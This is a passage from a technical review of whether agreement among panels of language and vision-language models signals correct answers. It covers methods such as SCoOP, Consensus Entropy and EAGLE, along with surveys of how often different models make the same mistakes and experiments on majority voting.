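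A serious side effect of the weights is that SCoOP can miss a confident error whenever the other models' answers vary even slightly. A model that chooses the same option ten times has an entropy of zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Yu and colleagues prevent this by adding a constant of one millionth, which gives the model an enormous weight. Suppose model A answers "30 days" all ten times, while model B answers "60 days" nine times and "30 days" once. B's entropy is 0.47, so A gets more than 99.999% of the weight. The system then reports almost no uncertainty, even though the models nearly always disagreed. If B had answered "60 days" all ten times, the weights would be equal and the disagreement would be obvious.

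The method still performed well on average. The researchers built 52 panels from 16 open models, which came from five families and had 2 to 78 billion parameters. They tested the panels on ScienceQA (952 school science questions), MMMU (825 college-level questions) and MMBench (950 questions about everyday images). One baseline takes a vote among the models and uses the spread of votes as the uncertainty. The other uses the answer and uncertainty of whichever model is most consistent.

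The table shows the ScienceQA results. The abstention score is the average accuracy on the questions the system still answers as it declines more and more of the uncertain ones.

| Panel and measure | SCoOP | Vote | Most consistent model | Average single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three largest models, AUROC | 0.866 | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.789 |
| Three largest models, abstention score | 0.907 | 0.840 | 0.818 | 0.853 |
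| 26 panels of 27–38 billion parameter models, AUROC | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.694 | – |
| The same 26 panels, abstention score | 0.876 | 0.823 | 0.774 | – |

The paper's summary features the highest figures, which come from a single panel of three models. The average over 26 panels is a better guide to what a new panel might achieve. Adding models made almost no difference, since the AUROC varied by no more than 0.006 between panels of two and panels of five.

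The voting baseline is also easy to beat. Three models can split only 3–0, 2–1 or 1–1–1, so a vote can't rank one unanimous answer above another. SCoOP uses 30 answers, so it can make much finer distinctions. Comparing SCoOP with the panel's best member, as Till and colleagues did for text, would be a harder test, but the paper reports results only for the average member.

SCoOP's advantage is in identifying doubtful answers, since its own answers are only about as accurate as those of a vote. With the largest models, it answered 71.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.1% for the vote and 72.9% for the most consistent model. It was much worse at identifying doubtful answers when the models were weak. With medium-sized models that were each right less than half the time, its AUROC was 0.59 to 0.61 on MMBench and 0.63 to 0.67 on MMMU.

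### Consensus Entropy: checking transcriptions

Agreement between models should be stronger evidence of accuracy when they copy text from an image, because a page has one correct transcription, apart from formatting, and many incorrect ones. An eight-digit invoice number, for example, has 99,999,999 wrong eight-digit readings, so two misreadings will rarely match by chance.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, built a method on this idea after studying 210 models' answers to questions about text in images. Each model transcribes the image once. A program counts the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one transcription into another, and divides that count by the length of the longer one. "INV-2071" and "INV-2011" differ in one character out of eight, so their distance is 0.125. The average distance between the models' transcriptions indicates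 how much they disagree.

If the disagreement score is at or below a threshold, usually 0.5, the system merges the transcriptions, giving more weight to those closest to the others. Above the threshold, it sends the image and all the transcriptions to a stronger model.

The entropy formula printed in the paper doesn't match this description. It converts similarities into shares and takes their entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. Three identical transcriptions therefore score 1.099, the maximum, and the score falls slightly when one differs. The results make sense only if the score rises with disagreement, so the experiments presumably used distances in some other way.

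To test the method against human judgement, people graded Qwen2.5-VL-72B's transcriptions of 1,000 pages from e-books, academic papers, textbooks and similar sources. A second model then tried to predict the grades, either by transcribing the same page so that a program could compare the two texts, or by scoring the first transcription against the page. The predictions are measured by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

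| Second model | All pages: compare texts | All pages: ask for a score | Worst pages: compare texts | Worst pages: ask for a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.0 | 40.0 | 65.4 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.3 | 36.1 | 67.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 51.0 | 39.8 | 69.6 | 52.8 |

Comparing texts worked better overall than asking for a score, and a small model compared them as well as a large one. Similarly, for text questions, a second model that answered for itself was a better check than one asked whether the first answer was correct. For the best pages, however, asking for a score worked better with two of the three models.

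The second model doesn't seem to need to come from a different developer either. In another test of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, comparing its output with other Qwen models' gave an AUROC of 0.918, and comparing it with InternVL's and GPT-4o's gave 0.923. Transcription may be unusual here, because errors that depend on small visual details can vary even between related models.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the task goes beyond copying text. OCRBench-V2 also asks models to interpret documents and solve problems in them. Three models had average scores between 0.47 and 0.53 across all 10,000 questions. On the roughly one-tenth of questions where answers agreed most closely, their scores rose only to about 0.79 or 0.80.

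Formatting can also create false disagreement. When other models answered "11.90", GPT-4o wrote a full sentence about the total on the receipt. After the researchers removed the extra words, its accuracy on the answers with the closest agreement rose from 84% to 93%.

Merging transcriptions often improves them. On OCRBench, an earlier test of reading text in images, 66% of three-model panels and 91% of five-model panels beat their best member. But on another benchmark, CC-OCR, two of the three published panels scored slightly below their best member.

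A score for a whole page is also a poor measure of disagreement about the most important detail. If two models disagree on one digit of the rent in a page of 2,000 characters, the distance between their transcriptions is 0.0005, and the system accepts the page. An agent that needs the rent should compare the models' readings of that figure separately.

### Agreement without visual support

Models can agree on a wrong answer because they all rely on the same common knowledge instead of the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on altered pictures, such as a five-legged dog and an Adidas shoe with four stripes. The models had answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17% accuracy at counting, and 76% of their answers matched the wrong answer predicted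 from common knowledge, so two of these models must on average have given the same wrong answer at least half the time.

Newer models do better but make the same kind of mistake. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 altered images with multiple-choice questions. The models averaged 92% accuracy on the ordinary versions and 50% on the altered ones, where people scored 98%. In 77% of their errors, the models chose the familiar number. The researchers did not measure agreement between models, but errors this concentrated would often be the same across models. A panel would then be least useful on unusual images, when a user most needs a warning.

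*Seeing Before Agreeing* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect such cases by asking each model to show which part of the image supports its answer. In a pilot study, Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and InternVL3.5 answered 300 questions about fine visual details and drew boxes around their evidence. The boxes counted as matching if those from every pair of models overlapped enough.

| Answers | Boxes | Right | Accuracy |
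|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | Match | 92 of 107 | 86% |
| All agree | Do not match | 66 of 85 | 78% |
| Disagree | Do not match | 57 of 108 | 53% |

Unanimous answers were more accurate when the boxes matched, but the evidence is weak because a gap of this size would arise by chance roughly one time in eight even if the boxes made no difference. The models were unanimously wrong on 34 questions, and comparing boxes missed 15 of these errors because the boxes matched. Agreement between answers was a much stronger signal of accuracy than agreement between boxes.

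The full method, EAGLE, uses the boxes to decide when to stop. It first classifies the question by the kind of evidence needed, such as one object, a relation between objects or a precise reading. Each model then gives an answer, boxes and a one-sentence claim about what the boxes show. EAGLE accepts the answer if all three models agree, their boxes overlap and their claims are compatible. Otherwise, each model receives the others' evidence, processes the image again and may revise its answer. If disagreement remains, EAGLE chooses the answer with the most votes among those whose supporting models have matching evidence. If no answer qualifies, it uses an ordinary vote.

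Across six benchmarks, EAGLE averaged 72.7%, compared with 69.6% for the same models when they discussed their answers in words and then voted, and 66.3% for Qwen alone. Removing the boxes but keeping the written descriptions lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 77.5% on the four benchmarks used for this comparison, so pointing to evidence seems to improve the answers. But the researchers chose the overlap threshold and the number of rounds that scored best in their own parameter tests, which may overstate the method's accuracy. On V\*Bench, which tests finding small objects, GLM alone did slightly better than EAGLE.

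In one example, three models had to say whether the letter J is visible in a picture of part of a keyboard. Under EAGLE, all three inspected the visible keys and correctly answered no. In the ordinary discussion, they assumed a full row of keys and settled on yes. Asking for visual evidence can prevent this kind of assumption. It might also have helped in the dental case, where two models did not mention the lower jaw.

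But boxes help only when they are right. Ding and colleagues asked models to draw boxes first, then included those boxes in the prompt. Qwen's accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 8% to 30%, but InternVL's fell from 11% to 7%. They also used photographs from which an object had been digitally removed. On the questions where Qwen still drew a box around the missing object, its accuracy was 47% without the boxes in the prompt and 0% with them. If all the models in a panel drew a box around the same missing object, they would pass EAGLE's overlap test.

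### What the benchmarks leave untested

None of the papers on SCoOP, Consensus Entropy or EAGLE reports separate results for medical images. MMMU covers many college subjects, but Yu and colleagues give only overall figures. None of the three groups deliberately tested images unlike the models' training data, such as scans from an unfamiliar machine. An unfamiliar type of image could make every model less accurate at once, and the results so far don't show whether the models would then disagree or make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues advise against using EAGLE in place of human judgement in medicine.

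The tasks are also narrower than the work many agents do. SCoOP needs a fixed list of options, which a radio operator or a dentist would not normally have. Consensus Entropy's human-graded pages come mainly from published and educational material, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform on a creased tenancy agreement with handwritten changes. Zhang and colleagues note that each new application needs its own threshold, and setting one in practice means checking a sample of the application's documents by hand.

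## Surveys of how often different models make the same mistake

The more often models make the same mistakes, the less an agent can trust their agreement. The experiments above measured shared errors for only a few panels. Public leaderboards allow much larger surveys because they record many models' answers to the same questions. Researchers can take the questions that two models both got wrong and count how often the wrong answers match.

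### An early survey

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) first tested a single model, asking GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each without the passages they referred to. On three questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he removed the questions too and left only the answer options, it still chose some options much more often than others.

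He then compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro. For each pair, he took the questions both had missed and compared the number of matching answers with the number expected if each model had picked a wrong option at random. Every pair matched more often than that. The smallest excess was 2.97 standard deviations and the median was 13.15. These figures are large partly because the test is long. The two models in a typical pair both missed about 4,600 questions, and with that many, 13 standard deviations is only about six percentage points above chance.

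On the 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, the share of models choosing the most common wrong answer ranged fairly evenly from about 23%, which random choice would produce, to 100%. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same answer that was marked wrong. For six of those seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right.

### How often wrong answers match

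Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two leaderboards to measure how often different models make the same mistake. One belongs to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and uses the MMLU-Pro questions. The other is HELM, run by Stanford University.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
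|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. The excess over chance on Hugging Face is far larger than the six points implied by Bradley's median, although the questions are the same. The match rate evidently depends heavily on which models a survey includes, and perhaps on how it collects their answers.

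Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, stand out among the HELM pairs. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave different wrong answers on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. An agency that put both on its panel would have paid for two models and received almost the same answers from each.

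The third dataset has no answer options. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs. They treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For two models of average quality from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Because fit is a matter of judgement, some of this correlation may come from a standard that the models shared with each other but not with the researchers.

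The 42% and 60% figures cover only questions that both models missed, so they correspond to m in the earlier formula and don't measure how often both are wrong. The appendix reports a figure that is more useful in practice, which is how often two models gave the same answer on questions that at least one of them missed. For a typical pair from different companies, that share was about 24% on both leaderboards, so comparing the two answers would have revealed a disagreement on roughly three quarters of these questions.

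### What predicts shared errors

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair contributes when the others stay the same. The next table shows the main results for the match rate, in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: average models from different companies | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
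| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Sizes one standard deviation further apart | −2.2 | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.6 |

Among the Hugging Face models, many of which are adaptations of one another, a shared company and architecture together add 14 points. On HELM, where most models come from large companies, accuracy matters about six times as much as having the same developer. Two accurate models from rival companies therefore tend to make the same mistakes more often than two mediocre ones. In the résumé ratings, accuracy had a similar effect, but a shared company had no clear effect.

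This also makes comparing answers less revealing. When two HELM models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the 24% figure rises to 32%, so they disagree on about two thirds of the questions that at least one of them misses.

The features account for 34% to 61% of the variation in the three datasets. The unexplained share is large enough to allow surprises like the Google and Writer pair, so a panel's owner can't work out from a list of specifications how much the models' mistakes overlap.

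Accurate models may also make the same mistakes because of the questions themselves. As models improve, they make fewer careless mistakes, so a growing share of the questions they still miss have faulty answer keys or very tempting wrong options. Suppose 2 questions in 100 have a faulty key, and every model answers both correctly but is marked wrong. Those 2 questions make up 5% of the shared errors of two weak models that are both marked wrong on 40 questions, but 25% for two strong models that are both marked wrong on 8. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options as equally attractive and all questions as equally hard.

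In the same study, when one model marked another's answers, it accepted mistakes that it would have made itself, so it overrated models less accurate than it was, especially those from its own company. The study also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, but applying to firms with different models gave them far fewer separate chances than it appeared to.

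### A similarity score that allows for accuracy

Raw agreement is a misleading guide to shared errors, since two excellent models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this. It has three steps:

- Observed agreement: c_obs = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o) × p₂(o)
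- Agreement expected by chance: c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)
- CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here p₁(o) is the probability that model 1 gives to option o, p̄₁ is the average probability it gives to the correct option, and k is the number of options. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as two independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative score means they agree less often than that. A score of 1 means they always agree.

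Suppose two models each choose one option per question with full confidence, and each answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Independent models with that accuracy would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65.3% of the questions. If these two agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. Two models that are right half the time and agree on 60% of the questions have almost the same CAPA, 0.40, because independent models with their accuracy would agree on 33.3%.

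Goel and colleagues applied the score to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group, leaving out pairs from the same developer. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

Even after the correction, CAPA still reflects some things other than shared beliefs. In the earlier example, models are wrong on 5% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones, with independent errors within each group. If they choose among three wrong options at random, CAPA is 0.35, although the models share only which questions they find hard. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain the trend and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, but they describe this analysis as preliminary.

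Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A consolidator might show the same bias when it weighs a panel's answers, but this experiment did not test one.

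### Newer models and other kinds of question

Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern among recent models. The average error correlation between leading judges from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The average was only 0.07 between a leading judge and an open-weight one (a model that anyone can download).

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, and found that choosing models from different developers made their errors only slightly less correlated. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 between families.

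Chen also counted how often every model fails at once. All 67 models in a larger pool failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that they would all fail 2.1% of the problems. Comparing models two at a time therefore seems to underestimate how often they all fail together.

Models' errors overlap even more on estimation tasks, where the answer is a number. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so even 30 models would count as about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not noticeably more alike among models from the same family than among the rest.

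*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. Part of any correlation like this comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters always say 50%, their errors match perfectly, because both miss each outcome by the same amount. The comparison with people is more informative than the 0.77 alone, but the people were answering different questions.

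### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) is a recent study closer to the letting agency's work. Its benchmark includes 305 four-option multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. Fifteen models answered them without internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 90.5%, and the weakest model scored 57.7%.

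All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only 5. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is probably not comparable with the 60% on HELM. The paper does not explain how it counted questions that only one or two models missed. If the 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question with one failing model would count as 100%, and questions with two failing models that guessed at random would average 67%.

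A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with an average of 74.6% for the individual models. The vote beat all but the best four models. If models of this accuracy had made independent errors, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors made it much less accurate.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so Manrique and colleagues concluded that the models collectively know the answers but that voting can't recover them. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The real models were obviously not guessing on every question, but when only one of them was right, it may well have been luck. Chen's results are consistent with this. All the models he tested failed on 12.7% of a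 set of hard science questions when he asked them without answer options, and on a smaller share when they could choose from a list.

The researchers also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers took as a sign that ability matters more than the developer. But this comparison included correct answers, so accurate models would be grouped together even if their errors had nothing in common. A score like CAPA would be a fairer test.

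### How much leading models still differ

Yang and Wang (2026) emphasise disagreement in the same kind of data. In *Benchmark Illusion*, they compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro and on the 448 science questions in GPQA. Among models that scored above 60%, pairs gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions. The prompts were fixed and the models did not sample their answers at random, so Yang and Wang attribute the differences to the models themselves.

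These results are consistent with the surveys of shared error. Two models that make mistakes independently and each answer 70% of ten-option questions correctly would disagree on about 50% of them. At 80% accuracy, they would disagree on about 36%. Most of Yang and Wang's pairs disagreed less often than that. Leading models can therefore share many more mistakes than chance predicts and still differ often enough for a comparison to be useful.

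Differences between models can change a study's conclusions. Yang and Wang reanalysed a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils, replacing the human graders with each of eight models in turn. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending only on the model. All eight estimates were below the original 0.44, so averaging them would not have recovered the human result. They also reanalysed a study of Russian television news, which had found that reports credited officials for good economic news more than they blamed them for bad news. Two of the eight models reversed that finding. One of those two, Gemma-3-27B, disagreed with gpt-oss-120B on half of the news fragments, a warning sign that is visible only when a researcher uses more than one model.

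Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a report by the company behind a fact-checking service, found similar variety in data from July 2026. Five leading systems with web search rated 997 claims from the service's users on a five-point scale from "True" to "False". They disagreed on 63% of the claims, and on 23% at least two verdicts were two or more steps apart. One system answered "True" and another "False" on only 34 claims. The study has no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it can't show which systems were right. Some of the disagreement may come from the systems finding different web pages or drawing the line between "True" and "Mostly True" in different places.

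Models also tend to disagree where people disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models labelled texts that three people had also labelled, and the models disagreed much more on the texts that the people had disagreed on. Some of the apparent independence between models therefore comes from ambiguity in the task, which would not help an agent find mistakes.

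*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides the clearest sign of independent errors. Across 62 tasks, the error scores of eight models had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's scores was only 0.12. These two models also scored best, contrary to the rule that better models make more similar errors. With so few tasks, a different selection might have given another result.

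### Why models make the same mistakes

Flawed answer keys are the easiest cause of shared errors to test, because people can recheck the questions. They explained six of Bradley's seven near-unanimous errors. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examined summaries that people had labelled as accurate or not. GPT and Gemini agreed with each other but not with the label on about 9% of the examples. After two people rechecked a sample, most of the gap between the models and the labels closed. Flawed keys matter much less on other tests. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answers, and removing those items changed the models' average error by only 5.3%. An agent's owner should therefore recheck the key wherever every model gives the same wrong answer, but should not expect flawed keys to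 explain most shared errors.

Tempting wrong options may also explain why models make the same mistake. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks against a stricter chance baseline. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely a model that misses a question is to choose each wrong option. If most models that miss a question choose option C, a pair that also chooses C counts as less surprising. Shared errors still exceeded this baseline. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, averages for groups of pairs ranged from about 0.09 to 0.17.

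That remainder may have causes other than shared beliefs. The baseline allows for tempting options but assumes that the two models fail on unrelated sets of questions. In the example with easy and hard questions, two models that share only which questions they find hard would score 0.13, in the middle of the observed range. Shared difficulty and tempting options could together account for much of the overlap, and no survey here has fully separated them from other causes.

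The position of an answer could also matter, since some models favour particular letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) compared 24 models and rotated the options so that the right answer appeared under each letter in turn. Apart from differences in overall skill, a preference for certain letters was the strongest pattern in the errors. But without one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, only a marginal pattern remained. Rotating the options is still a simple precaution when comparing small models on multiple-choice questions.

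Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions in the Colombian benchmark that the fewest models got right, and found that models missed them for varied reasons. Two questions referred to a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and one depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training. On two others the right answer was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid. One had a misprinted option, "thirty percent (10%)". The rest were ambiguous, disputed or unusually specific. Adding the resolution to the prompt would help with the first two questions, but more diverse training would not.

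Common training data is the most often mentioned explanation for shared mistakes and the hardest to test. It fits well with the finding that vision-language models gave the familiar counts for altered pictures. It also fits the results of *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), in which eight models judged whether an argument would change a person's belief. Their judgements conflicted with the human labels in 41% to 46% of cases, yet the models agreed with one another far more than any of them agreed with people. Shared training text could produce this pattern, but so could similar post-training. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that a different architecture did not seem to be enough to make errors more diverse. Isolating the effect of data would require otherwise similar models trained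 on separate collections of text, which none of these surveys had.

Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, could also pass on mistakes. Partly for this reason, Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer. The trend remained, so distillation within a company cannot fully explain it. However, developers can also train on a rival's outputs, and leaving out same-developer pairs would not exclude those cases. The effect of a shared company in Kim and colleagues' regression is consistent with distillation, shared data or the same engineering habits.

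### Choosing models by their errors

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) shows that developers' names can be a misleading guide to which models make the same mistakes. The researchers expected a Gemma model to make different mistakes from a similar Qwen model, but the errors of the Gemma judge and the larger Qwen judge overlapped more than those of any other pair of different models, including the two Qwen judges. When they replaced a judge's verdict with that of another set-up, accuracy rose by 10.0 points where the errors overlapped least and by 3.0 points where they overlapped most. They tried only six set-ups, so the link between overlap and accuracy gain is only suggestive.

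Measuring errors requires questions with known answers, but Tieman and Markou found a rough indicator of shared error that can be computed without them. They collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and tested how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' replies together. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together produces a file not much larger than compressing one alone. After they corrected for how often each character appears, the fifth of model pairs whose replies had the least in common had about half as much excess shared error as the fifth whose replies had the most in common. Comparing the meaning of the replies showed no such difference. The relationship is too weak (a rank correlation of −0.22) to certify a particular pair, but it could help an owner decide which models to test first.

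## Experiments on whether the majority answer is true

Models that share many errors can still produce a useful majority, as they did in the Colombian law test. But an owner who knows which model is best can use that one alone, so a vote is worth the cost only if it beats that model.

It also matters whether the votes come from one model or several, because repeating a question to one model removes random variation but keeps the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and another only 30% of the time. If it answers each question 25 times, the majority will almost certainly be right on the first question and wrong on the second. Its accuracy over the pair is 50% with or without the vote.

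### Twenty-five answers from each of five models

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of vote on questions with two possible answers. They used 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 common-sense questions from Com2Sense, 100 forecasts of events after the models' training, and 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters answered each question 25 times at a setting that makes answers vary.

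The table compares a single answer with the majority of 25 from the same model, as percentages correct.

| Model | Facts: single answer | Facts: majority | Expert questions: single answer | Expert questions: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61 | 61 | 27 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74 | 80 | 10 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80 | 80 | 12 | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 77 | 28 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70 | 70 | 21 | 20 |

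Using 25 times as many answers did not consistently improve accuracy. The largest improvement, six points for gpt-oss-20B on factual questions, is within the margin of error for 100 questions. With so few questions, the experiment could also have missed a real gain of a few points.

The common-sense results are harder to interpret. For three of the four models tested, the majority was about 24 points less accurate than a single answer. A difference in the prompts, or in how the program read the answers, seems a more likely cause than indecision in the models. Indecision could produce this gap if a model were nearly certain whenever its majority was right and often undecided when it was wrong. But an undecided model would often change its majority answer when sampled again, and these majorities changed only 1.5% of the time between two sampling settings.

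Pooling all 125 answers from the five models didn't help consistently either. The researchers tried a plain majority, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, and votes weighted by how popular the models expected each answer to be. They also tried the "surprisingly popular" rule, which chooses the answer that gets more votes than predicted. For example, suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% wrongly say yes, but the group predicts on average that 92% will. "No" gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly chooses it.

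The rule works only if an informed minority know the answer and expect most others to get it wrong. The models rarely seem to include such a minority. On the expert questions, choosing the opposite of what the rule recommended was right 80% of the time. The paper's appendix reports large gains from the rule on these questions, but its figures for single models show little or no gain.

The expert questions are an unusually harsh test because Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models could answer. Models therefore tend to be wrong together on the remaining yes-or-no questions, and can score far below the 50% that guessing would give. The letters that tenants send to a letting agency have not been filtered this way.

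On the forecasts, single answers and votes were both right about half the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard this as their clearest test, but it mainly shows that a vote can't create information that none of the models has. Models sometimes have useful information about the future. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) cites a tournament of 31 questions in which the combined forecasts of twelve models were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people.

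Models can also agree when a question has no correct answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 random strings of characters, each followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models chose the same letter more often than their individual letter preferences would predict, with a score of up to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. They may have been reacting to the same irrelevant cue, such as a letter in the string.

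The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, concludes that agreement does not prove that an answer is true, but may be a sign that the question needs extra checking. Treating agreement as a warning makes more sense for questions that invite a well-known mistake than for ordinary questions, on which unanimous answers are usually right more often than divided ones.

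### Why mathematics and code are different

Repeated sampling has a much better record in mathematics and programming, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute to the ability to check answers. When software can test a program or check a proof, one correct candidate among 200 may be enough, whereas a vote succeeds only if the correct answer is the most common.

Checking can't be the whole explanation, though, because majority votes often succeed in mathematics without it. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of 128 problems in the MATH benchmark. The most common answer was wrong on only 4% to 26% of the problems, depending on the model.

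One reason is that a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. If a model gets the right answer 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten other numbers, each wrong number gets 7% and the right answer wins easily. On a yes-or-no question, an answer with 30% of the votes loses because the other answer has 70%.

This advantage shrinks when the wrong answers agree. On the MATH problems where the most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers. When more than one model failed a problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. A checker could reject that answer, but it can't select a correct one if every candidate is wrong.

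### How often strong agreement is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, by Kaihua Ding, examines whether the size of a majority indicates how reliable its answer is. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA and from AIME, a mathematics competition.

The next table shows the GPQA results. Agreement counts as strong when at least 80% of a model's answers match.

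| Model | Runs with strong agreement | Majority right in all runs | Majority right when agreement was strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

An agent that accepted every strong majority from GPT-4.1, the largest model, would have been wrong 48% of the time, only slightly less often than one that accepted every majority. Agreement was a better sign of a correct answer for the mini model, especially when it reasoned step by step.

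Many of these errors were stable. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every participant who ran the question got a confident wrong answer. Some of the apparent confidence came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the mini model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer had the same text in every order on only 35% of the questions. Shuffling the options can therefore expose some false confidence without a second model.

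Agreement was more useful for saving money. A system that stopped sampling once a clear majority had formed needed 60% fewer answers without making more errors.

Ding also compared GPT-4.1's majority answers with those of three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 48% to 63% of the questions, or about 22 to 29. For each pair of models, 6 to 10 of the shared answers were wrong, an error rate somewhere between 21% and 45%. When a single Claude model's own answers strongly agreed, they were wrong 20% to 43% of the time.

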